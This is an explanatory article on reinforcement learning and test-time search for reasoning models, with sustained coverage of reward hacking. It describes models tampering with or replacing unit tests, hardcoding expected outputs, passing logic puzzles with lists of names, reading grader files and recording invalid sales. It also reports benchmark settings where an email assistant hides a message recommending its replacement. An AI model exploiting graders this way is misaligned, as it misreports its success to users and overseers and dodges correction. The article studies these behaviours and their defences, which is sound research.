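# Test-time reasoning and sampling on top of reinforcement-learned reasoning models

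## Two stages at which a reasoning model is optimised

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The first widely known examples were OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn through this training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

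After training, optimisation often resumes when someone uses the model, but on a single problem. The model may reason for longer, or the system around it may generate several attempts and keep the best, or build a solution step by step and drop the weak branches. Engineers call this test-time compute or inference-time scaling. Both stages favour outputs that score well, so errors in the scoring can lead either stage to favour outputs that only look right.

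### One programming problem, from pretraining to answer

One example task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. After sorting, the median is the middle value if the list has odd length, or the mean of the two middle values if it has even length. Five unit tests decide whether an attempt passes. Each test is a short program that runs the function on an input and compares the result with the right answer. All five happen to use lists of odd length.

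The pipeline begins with a pretrained model, trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model contains plenty of knowledge but is unlikely to answer a question and then stop. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the correct name, then continues with text about executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. Lambert divides post-training into fine-tuning on instructions, fine-tuning on human preferences, and the newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or a reference answer supplies the reward.

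At every point in the pipeline the model is a *policy*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, defines as a probability distribution over responses, given a prompt. Suppose that for the median prompt the policy puts 50% of its probability on correct programs, 40% on programs that fail a test, and 10% on programs that pass all five tests but are wrong, because they sort the list and return a middle element whatever its length.

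A *grader* is whatever scores an output, either in training or when the model is used. In the median example, the grader is the five tests. For an essay, it might be a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. A *verifier* is a grader that checks whether an answer or a step is correct. The five tests are a verifier, and so is an answer checker that compares a final number with a reference. The middle-element program is a *false positive*, a wrong output that the grader accepts. A program that stores the five expected results and returns them is also a false positive, but it is a case of *grader exploitation*, or reward hacking, as well, because it scores well without doing the task at all. Both programs get the full *proxy reward*, which is the score the grader computes, but not the *true reward*, which is the quality the user wants, in this case the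 right median for every list.

In each iteration of RLVR, the policy writes a batch of attempts, each with its own chain of thought. Attempts that pass the tests earn 1, and the others earn 0. An update to the model's weights then raises the probability of the passing sequences, including their reasoning, and lowers that of the rest. The update does not distinguish the correct programs from the middle-element ones, since both earned 1.

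The shift towards high-scoring outputs that this loop produces is the *training-time pressure*. *KL divergence* measures how far it has moved the policy, in units called nats: a policy that used to choose evenly among four programs and now always writes one of them has moved by ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Developers often charge the policy for this distance. In the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Liu and colleagues set it out, training maximises

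E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the grader's score, π the policy under training and π_ref a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The constant τ sets the price of a nat. With τ at 0.1, the move of 1.39 nats is worth making only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.139. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the charge: a policy that maximises an imperfect reward model without restraint may drift far from its starting point and exploit the model's weaknesses. Lambert makes the same point about preference training, where the reward is at best a proxy for what people want.

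After training, a user submits the median task. The system uses extra computation on this request and returns an answer that scores better, by some standard, than the policy's first attempt would have. This further shift is the *decision-time pressure*. It doesn't change the weights and applies only to that problem, but much like training, it changes the distribution of answers that users receive.

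### Three ways to spend computation on an answer

The simplest way to use more computation at test time is to let the model reason longer within one attempt, which is controlled by a setting or token budget called *reasoning effort*. In its developer guide to reasoning models, OpenAI lists values from "none" to "max", although each model supports only some of them, and says that models typically use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. With more tokens, a model working on the median function can try an example by hand, notice the even-length case and rewrite its code. This doesn't require an outside grader, because the model does any checking itself, using habits shaped by reinforcement learning. If it can also run the tests, they become part of its reasoning.

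Selecting among whole answers requires a grader when the model is used. In the simplest method, *best-of-n*, the system draws n answers, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the system draws four programs from the median policy, runs the same five tests on each, and chooses at random if several pass. At least one program passes in 97% of runs. The user gets a correct function in 81% of runs, up from 50% with a single attempt, and a false positive in 16%, up from 10%.

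A related figure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For the median policy, pass@4 is 94%. The difference between 94% and 81% comes entirely from the grader's errors. In about one run in eight, the four samples included a correct program but the system returned a wrong one. Pass@k therefore measures what a perfect selector could achieve and overstates what a user gets from an imperfect one.

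Measured results from repeated attempts also depend heavily on the model. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software without its source code, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If all tasks had been equally hard for Sol and its attempts independent, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. The shortfall suggests that Sol repeatedly failed the same tasks.

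Tree search selects among intermediate steps, before any answer is finished. The policy proposes several next steps, a verifier scores each partial solution, and the system keeps the most promising ones, extends them and repeats. On the median task, the first choice might be between sorting the list and averaging its largest and smallest values, and a good verifier would reject the second immediately. Unit tests cannot run on half a program, so the verifier usually has to be a learned model that estimates how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct answer. Its errors also have many more chances to affect the outcome than those of a best-of-n grader, because the search uses the verifier at every branching, while best-of-n uses its grader once per finished answer.

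### From o1 to the parallel modes of 2026

OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 and presented reinforcement learning and thinking time as two separate ways to raise accuracy. A more expensive "pro mode" followed in December. OpenAI's developer page for that version, *o1-pro*, attributes the better answers to more compute and harder thinking. *Higher Reasoning*, an article on the launch, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the algorithm. It also cited work at Google that allotted tokens at inference according to the prompt's difficulty, which made the computation four times as efficient and let a model outperform one 14 times its size.

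DeepSeek made the training method public in January 2025, when it released R1's weights and a description of how it trained the model. Lambert credits Tülu 3, an earlier open project, with introducing RLVR to instruction-following models, and R1 with scaling it up for reasoning. OpenAI's o3 soon outscored o1-ioi, a version of o1 with a hand-built selection procedure for programming contests, without using any such procedure, so it was not obvious that elaborate selection would remain useful as training improved. Parallel computation at the time of use nevertheless became a regular product. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking-pro as its ordinary thinking model with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, and it described GPT-5.5 Pro in the same terms in the GPT-5.5 card.

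According to the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI generally treats the plain model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tests Pro separately only where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. OpenAI therefore mostly measured the effect of training-time pressure and inferred that the added decision-time pressure would not change the results much.

OpenAI discloses less about the pro setting for its newer models. Its developer guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, offers pro mode on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models as a setting independent of reasoning effort. OpenAI describes the mode as "more model work" and bills the total at the model's standard token rates, but does not explain in the guide how this work produces a single answer. It did not explain this when it announced GPT-6 Astra Pro either. Parallel sampling is a reasonable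 guess, given what the company wrote about GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI has disclosed more about a different kind of parallelism, in which several agents divide a task. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced two settings above the previous maximum. The "max" setting gives the model more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise. The "ultra" setting coordinates four agents by default, each working on its own part of the task, and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%. This gain is weak evidence about best-of-n, which draws several complete answers and keeps one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists both pro mode and multi-agent operation for the newer family, and describes Astra as trained to divide work among subagents that run in parallel.

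Google's parallel mode is called Deep Think. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model generates many ideas at once and considers them together, revising or combining them before it answers. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits the mode's benchmark scores to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that this newer version, from February 2026, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The two differ in model version as well as mode, so the comparison doesn't show how much the parallel reasoning contributed.

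The two stages also overlap in Deep Think. Google developed new reinforcement learning techniques for it that, according to InfoQ (2025), encourage the model to use its extended reasoning paths to test several hypotheses at once. This training prepares the policy for test-time search, as does Astra's training in delegation. A policy trained to produce candidates for a selector may respond to selection differently from one trained only to answer alone.

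### What happens to the grader's errors

If the grader has errors, a model can learn to exploit them during training. Test-time search can then multiply that exploitation, add little to it, or correct it. Small changes to the median example produce each of these outcomes.

Suppose that, on a harder task, training has left the policy with a 2% chance of writing a correct program and a 3% chance of writing a false positive, an incorrect program that passes the tests. Someone who looks at single attempts will see a false positive about once in 33 tries and may well dismiss it. If the system instead draws 100 attempts and returns one that passes the same tests, almost every run finds a passing program, and in about 60% of runs that program is a false positive. Search has made a rare fault the usual outcome, though it has not changed the ratio of false positives to correct programs among those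 that pass, which was set by training. With a reward model, which gives graded scores instead of a pass or a fail, the ratio itself can worsen as the number of attempts grows, if the highest scores tend to go to outputs that the model overrates.

Suppose instead that after training, 98% of attempts already pass the tests. Selecting with the same tests can then only replace the 2% that fail. However many of the passing programs are wrong, the user would get them almost as often from single attempts, so best-of-n does little good or harm.

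Correcting a fault that training rewarded requires information that the training grader lacked. A sixth test with an even-length list would reject the programs that return the middle element, and best-of-n would then select against the fault. Longer reasoning might correct the fault without a new test if it leads the model to check the even-length case, but it might equally give the model time to work out what the tests don't cover. Developers have documented released models that exploit their tests, so this second outcome is a real possibility.

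The grader's score can rise in all three outcomes, so telling them apart requires a measure of true reward that neither stage has optimised against, such as human inspection or tests held out from both training and selection.

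## What reinforcement learning against an imperfect grader teaches

Test-time search starts from a policy that training has already shaped around the grader's errors. The damage depends more on the kind of error than on how often the grader errs. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. A single update is enough to show how it handles a false positive.

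### One update of GRPO

The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt, and the grader scores each of them, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of grader errors in RLVR, give the formula as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

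where r_i is the score of answer i, std is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, and a larger advantage produces a stronger push.

If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. A pass gets a larger advantage when fewer answers pass. Its advantage is 1 when 8 of 16 answers pass and 3.87 when only one does.

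Now suppose that none of the 16 answers is correct, but one passes by exploiting the grader. The mean score is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the exploit is the only answer with a positive advantage, 3.87, and the other fifteen each get −0.26. A solution whose only error is in its last line gets the same advantage as gibberish. If one of the other fifteen had been correct and passed, it and the exploit would each have had an advantage of 2.65.

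Groups like this occur in practice. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models on short Python problems, with programs sampled in groups of eight. In 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model, every pass was a false positive.

### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

Consider first a grader that errs at random. It passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, whatever they look like. A correct answer then scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Subtracting the group mean removes whatever the two have in common, which leaves a gap of 0.7, where a perfect grader would have produced a gap of 1. The general expression for the gap is

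J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

When J is above zero, training still favours correct answers, but more slowly. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero training favours wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal without changing its direction.

Policies can learn despite a surprising amount of such noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark although the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed at 30% reversals, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. A delay can also become a permanent loss when the training budget is fixed, because the run ends before the policy catches up.

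Training can amplify a grader error that the policy can trigger. Suppose the grader passes any answer with a certain feature, such as a keyword or an altered test file, and 5% of answers have it. The other 95% are honest attempts with a 20% chance of being correct. The average score is then 0.24. An answer with the feature scores 0.76 above that, while an honest attempt scores, on average, 0.04 below it. The update therefore makes the feature more common, which raises the average score and puts honest attempts further below it. Once half the answers have the feature, an honest attempt is, on average, 0.4 below the average score. Random errors can't become more common in this way, because they have no feature for the policy to reproduce.

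The process stops when every answer has the feature, because all scores are then equal and all advantages are zero. How much ability the policy retains depends on what else it learned along with the feature.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where an exact checker can always give the true reward. Two open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, both began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the exact checker. In each further run, the researchers corrupted the checker in one way and tracked the true reward, which they did not use for training.

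Moderate random errors in the grader delayed learning but mostly didn't change the final result. False negatives tied to a format had the same effect, because the model dropped the format and then improved as usual. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English caused only a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to fool the software that identified the language.

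False positives did more harm. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was passing by about the fiftieth update, and true accuracy stalled. When it accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword, the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" as the keyword and 0.6% with "python". The model could put "Certainly" before its ordinary working, whereas "python" triggered a habit of writing code and then making up the output.

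To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t, C(t), as the average true advantage, computed with the exact checker, of all answers that contain t. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually died out before the policy could exploit them.

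The error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the outcome. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses the checker accepted, allowing only overestimates or only underestimates. This lowered the initial false positive rate but produced worse results than the full range, especially for OLMo, presumably because the reward pushed the model's estimates in one direction.

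These errors were planted on a simple task, and no developer would deliberately reward the word "Certainly", but real graders have comparable weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language model judge that approved a stock opening phrase. The policy learned to exploit this, and 94% of its outputs became that phrase.

### Test suites with natural gaps

Most false positives from unit tests are ordinary mistakes that the tests miss, like the middle-element program in the median example, and involve no keyword. Zhang studied how such gaps affect training, and registered the main hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

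The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 further tests per problem. One arm trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward even though they let some wrong programs pass. The other arm differed only in using the extra tests as the reward. Each arm had five runs of 400 updates, and both were scored with the extra tests on held-out problems.

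The arm with the leaky grader received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other arm, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out problems. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. The policy also did not exploit the grader's errors more as training went on. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise.

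The 8.37-point reward gap mostly measures how lenient the tests are, and is not by itself evidence that the policy had learned to exploit them. The two arms had different graders, and the leaky one was more lenient even before training, when 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives from this model and found that only about 48% were actually wrong programs. Most of the rest had other causes, such as defects in the extra tests.

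A longer follow-up, also preregistered, trained two other models for 800 updates and again found no growth in false positives. The evidence is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model but weak for Llama-3.2-1B, because its test had roughly a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise over the run.

One likely reason the feedback loop did not start here is that the policy had no general trick to learn. On the problem that produced the most false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without spreading them. A mistake that passes on one problem also doesn't help on the next, whereas a keyword or an altered test file works on every problem. GRPO in this experiment had no KL penalty, so a penalty for moving away from the starting policy can't explain the stability. Still,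 these were very small models on short problems. A larger model might recognise that a suite tests only a few cases and write programs for those cases alone, which would be a general trick.

A large group averages out the grader's mistakes only if those mistakes are largely independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, based on 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. By the usual formula, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), eight verdicts with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The clustering was strong for answers with square roots or intervals and close to zero for answers with units attached, which suggests that a shared answer format is partly responsible. Shared difficulty may also contribute, because a hard prompt can produce errors in all eight answers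 at once.

It is unclear how much harm the correlation does. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so an error that affects all eight answers equally cancels out, and the model learns nothing from that group rather than learning the wrong thing. When Xin switched between four rule-based checkers, at most 0.83% of groups had an answer whose advantage changed sign, though all four checkers could make the same mistakes.

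Some papers conclude that an imperfect grader is good enough, others that noisy rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026, argue that most of this conflict can be explained by whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular problems have effects between these two. Zhang's leaky tests did no measurable harm, but in another experiment, wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. The pattern fits the mechanism of GRPO well, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few policies had more than 32 billion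 parameters, and none of the studies trained agents on long tasks.

### How a rare exploit becomes common

An experiment with Qwen3 4B, another small open model, shows how quickly a general trick can spread. The researchers trained it with GRPO, in groups of 16, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. In one version, a flaw allowed a submitted program to replace the tests meant to judge it. The prompt named the test function but did not point out the flaw. Before training, only 0.09% of responses exploited the flaw or tried to, so about one group in 70 would have contained an attempt.

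The model found the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 updates. After 200, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of its responses to the evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also tampered with the tests. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole response, so when tampering accompanies a correct solution, it reinforces both. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole never or almost never exploited it, so ordinary coding practice did not produce the behaviour.

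Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples, so it matters whether earlier training has made an exploit a little more likely. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a number game in which the model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model submits its solution as a program alongside a test file, and it can edit both. Passing the test file earns the proxy reward. A separate check of the arithmetic gives the true reward, which is not used in training.

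Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the tests. The researchers then tried fine-tuning models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the tests, which is common practice, but o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. About 1.2% of the examples they kept, fewer than 200, were exploits.

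After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not exploited the tests without it, reached exploitation rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after fine-tuning on the same examples, and two smaller models remained below 20%. In a separate test with 2,000 examples in every condition, raising the proportion of exploits from 5% to 10% or 20% made exploitation start earlier in all three small models and raised its final level in two of them.

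The behaviour also carried over to HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems. Khalifa and colleagues had a language model judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were exploits. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share judged to be exploits rose from 4% before the fine-tuning to 41% after reinforcement learning on the number game. The method also changed, from altering the tests to writing the expected results into the program, so the models had learned something broader than one trick. These percentages are less certain than those for the number game because they depend on the judging model, whose agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

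### Hardening the grader and combining graders

The easiest remedy is to remove exploits before reinforcement learning can amplify them. When Khalifa and colleagues deleted the exploiting examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, exploitation stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%, the best result of any remedy they tried. Penalising exploits during training also worked, and true accuracy recovered. Adding strict instructions to the prompt suppressed exploitation too, but the strictest version reduced true accuracy to zero. Filtering needs a reliable check of every example, which is simple for arithmetic and much harder for most other tasks.

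A penalty for exploiting the grader works only as well as the detector that triggers it. In the LeetCode experiment, a penalty based on a perfect detector kept exploitation at about 0%. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, exploitation averaged 15%, because one run learned to exploit the grader while the others did not. An average can therefore hide how much runs differ, since a given run tends either to avoid exploitation or to exploit heavily.

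Occasional access to a perfect grader is of limited help. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker for one update in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use it for every second update. Even then, the policy in most cases kept producing the trigger, but it also learned to solve the problem.

Developers can also repair the grader itself, and an audit that takes little compute can show where to begin. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and compared the two test suites' verdicts. This comparison predicted quite accurately where false positives would collect during training, and 18 of the 250 problems accounted for about half of them. Agents can run commands and edit files, so their tests need protection as well as better coverage. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Scalable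 Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Their system first moves the grading into a separate environment that the agent can't modify. One model then attacks the grader, another repairs it, and further checks confirm that legitimate solutions still pass. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out.

GPT-5.6-Luna hardened 102 command-line tasks, and stronger models then attacked them. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

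| Attacking model | No view of the grader: before | after | Grader's code visible: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 7.8% | 82.4% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 40.2% |

Honest success rates changed by only about two points, so the repairs didn't work by making the tasks harder. But attackers who could read the grader's code still succeeded in 40% to 63% of attempts. Neither condition quite matches reinforcement learning, in which the policy usually cannot read the grader but gets thousands of graded attempts to find its weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues measured attacks by existing models and did not train a policy against the hardened tasks, so it is unclear how long the repairs would hold up in training.

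Another approach is to combine graders that fail in different ways. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) graded an assistant's actions in a simulated phone, using exact checks for details such as an email's recipient and a language model for the wording. On 450 trajectories labelled by people, 99% of those the combined grader accepted were correct, compared with 53% when a language model did all the grading. But when the researchers used an early version of the combined grader as a reward, the policy learned to send meaningless messages that the language model accepted. Adding a style check stopped this. High accuracy on existing trajectories thus gave little warning of the flaws the policy would exploit when trained against the grader.

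*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a more elaborate combination for software repair. Unit tests supply the basic reward. A language model screens out tasks whose tests don't match their instructions, and a monitor examines the agent's whole record of commands and file changes and penalises shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. Averaged over three benchmarks, adding the monitor reduced the share of attempts that passed by a recognised shortcut from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

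The same monitor that shaped the reward also produced these figures, so any shortcut it didn't detect would count as a legitimate pass, and the true improvement may be smaller. The team tried to limit this problem by reviewing fresh attempts throughout training and adding new shortcuts to the monitor's list as they appeared.

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy becomes more capable, so developers have to keep improving the grader along with the model. The experience with Gaia2 fits this view. Zhang's result shows that some gaps do little harm for a long time, at least in small models, and continual improvement may matter mainly for graders with weaknesses that a model can exploit on many tasks. It is also hard to say which repairs will last. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against triggerable false positives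 during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

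## Longer reasoning and the exploitation of graders

Reinforcement learning can make a model tend to exploit graders, and whether it does so on a new problem may depend on how long it thinks. Several studies have tested whether higher reasoning effort makes exploitation more or less common.

### A chain of thought as a search

In a long chain of thought, the model usually proposes an approach, tries it on an example or looks for a contradiction, and revises or drops it if the check fails. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) treats this as a search inside the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Such searching emerges from RLVR. Failed attempts stay in the context, so a later proposal can respond to them, unlike in best-of-n, which draws its answers separately.

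According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model that searches in its own reasoning must internalise a way to evaluate candidates. RLVR rewards whatever the grader accepts, so the model may learn to check whether an answer would pass, which is usually but not always the same as checking whether it is right. A model that can see the five median tests might therefore accept the middle-element program once it passes them all.

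A longer search can raise the rates of both correct solutions and exploits without changing their ratio, as happens with best-of-n against fixed tests. Suppose that each approach the model considers has a 5% chance of being a correct solution and a 2% chance of being an exploit, and that the model submits the first one it predicts will pass. If it can consider up to five approaches, it solves the problem in 22% of runs and exploits the grader in 9%. With up to 50 approaches, those rates rise to 70% and 28%.

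Now suppose the model uses part of the larger budget to reconsider, and discards nine out of ten exploits it finds. Exploitation then falls to about 4%, below the rate for the short search. The model solves about 90% of problems because the discarded exploits no longer end the search early.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, describe how longer reasoning could either reduce or increase the exploitation of graders. If models exploit graders by instinct and tend to reason in broadly aligned ways, more reasoning should lead them to reconsider. If exploitation is deliberate and depends on reasoning, more reasoning should increase it.

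### Rules, lists and renamed trains

One of the clearest cases of exploitation rising with effort involves a logic puzzle about trains. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of eastbound and westbound trains, with facts such as the colour of each car. The task was to find the underlying pattern in the trains' attributes and write it as a minimal logical rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one, for example that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

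The ordinary verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting labels with the true ones. An answer can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without stating any pattern. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes submitted a plain list. In one case the larger GPT-5 wrote what looked like a rule but was in effect a list, because it referred to particular cars by name.

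Helff and colleagues used *isomorphic verification* to catch these shortcuts. They renamed every train and car, kept the colours and other attributes, and tested the same answer again. The renamed puzzle has the same logical structure, so a real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. Any answer that passes the original puzzle but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The method needs only the final answer, so it also works on models whose developers hide the reasoning.

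The benchmark had 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of complexity, and each model answered each puzzle once. The table shows GPT-5-mini's results at its three effort settings. A solution counts as genuine if it also passes after renaming.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens per puzzle, approximate | Genuine solutions | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 4,900 | 68% | 32 |
| High | 13,100 | 80% | 84 |

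Between low and high effort, GPT-5-mini gained about 250 genuine solutions and 84 shortcuts, or roughly three to one. A longer search doesn't fully explain the shortcuts, because their share of passing answers also rose with effort. In the hardest quarter of the puzzles, they made up about 24% of passing answers at medium effort and 35% at high effort. In the harder half of the benchmark, the model found about 85 genuine rules at low effort and took no shortcuts, though about 15 would be expected at the medium-effort ratio. Extra reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to exploit the grader, perhaps because it turned to a list after several attempts at a rule had failed.

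Long reasoning alone did not produce shortcuts. The open model OLMo-3 32B used more tokens than GPT-5-mini at high effort and took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which received more RLVR under the same set-up, took 13. Helff and colleagues also found no shortcuts in the models they classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral reasoning models. The contrast with RLVR-trained models is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and the Ministral models wrote valid logical syntax in only 47% to 61% of their answers, so many of their answers could not have passed even with a shortcut.

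Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence about the cause by training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, for about 500 updates each time, and changing only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the reward measured with the original names and the reward measured after renaming rose together until about update 250. The first then kept rising while the second levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With isomorphic verification, the gap stayed near zero.

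Training with a verifier that accepts lists can therefore lead a model to write them, and making the verifier reject lists removes the incentive. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, and it didn't vary reasoning effort. It explains how the tendency can arise in training, while the GPT-5-mini results show how reasoning effort can bring it out in a model that already has it.

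### What reasoning training contributes

Released models may also carry such a tendency over to graders they have never met. To test this, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which an unintended action scores well:

- In two programming settings, one easy and one hard, a unit test expects a wrong output.
- In a data-entry setting, one of the task files is empty, and a loose check accepts an invented answer.
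- A sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.
- A customer-service agent can withhold the rating link from angry customers.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it.
- In two multiple-choice settings, the prompt reveals that a wrong or misaligned option will earn a high score.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reasoning training. The second model exploited its setting more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. An increase of 170% would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings, among which the researchers count data entry, and 43% in the others. The developers had trained these models largely on mathematics and code, so the models may have carried over exploits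 that training rewarded, or habits of reasoning that happen to favour exploitation. The researchers could not separate these explanations without access to the training runs.

Three of the pairs change two things at once, because the first model answers without long reasoning and the second reasons at length. In the OLMo pair, both models reason. Its developers fine-tuned the first on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, then applied preference training and reinforcement learning to produce the second. This pair comes closest to isolating reinforcement learning, and it had the smallest increase, 32%. That may understate the effect, because QwQ-32B and R1 had themselves gone through reinforcement learning, and a model can learn to exploit graders from examples written by such models.

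Part of the increase in exploitation may also reflect greater skill. The models without reasoning training had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that can't get far enough to submit anything can't exploit the check.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a much larger gap between two related models. The benchmark's agents process data, investigate logs and speed up code in multi-step tasks. Every task can be solved honestly, but each also allows shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or reading the grader's files. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was much higher in all four families of tasks.

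DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share their architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Thaman notes that the whole post-training pipeline differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's higher rate could partly come from lacking the supervised training that makes V3 behave like an assistant.

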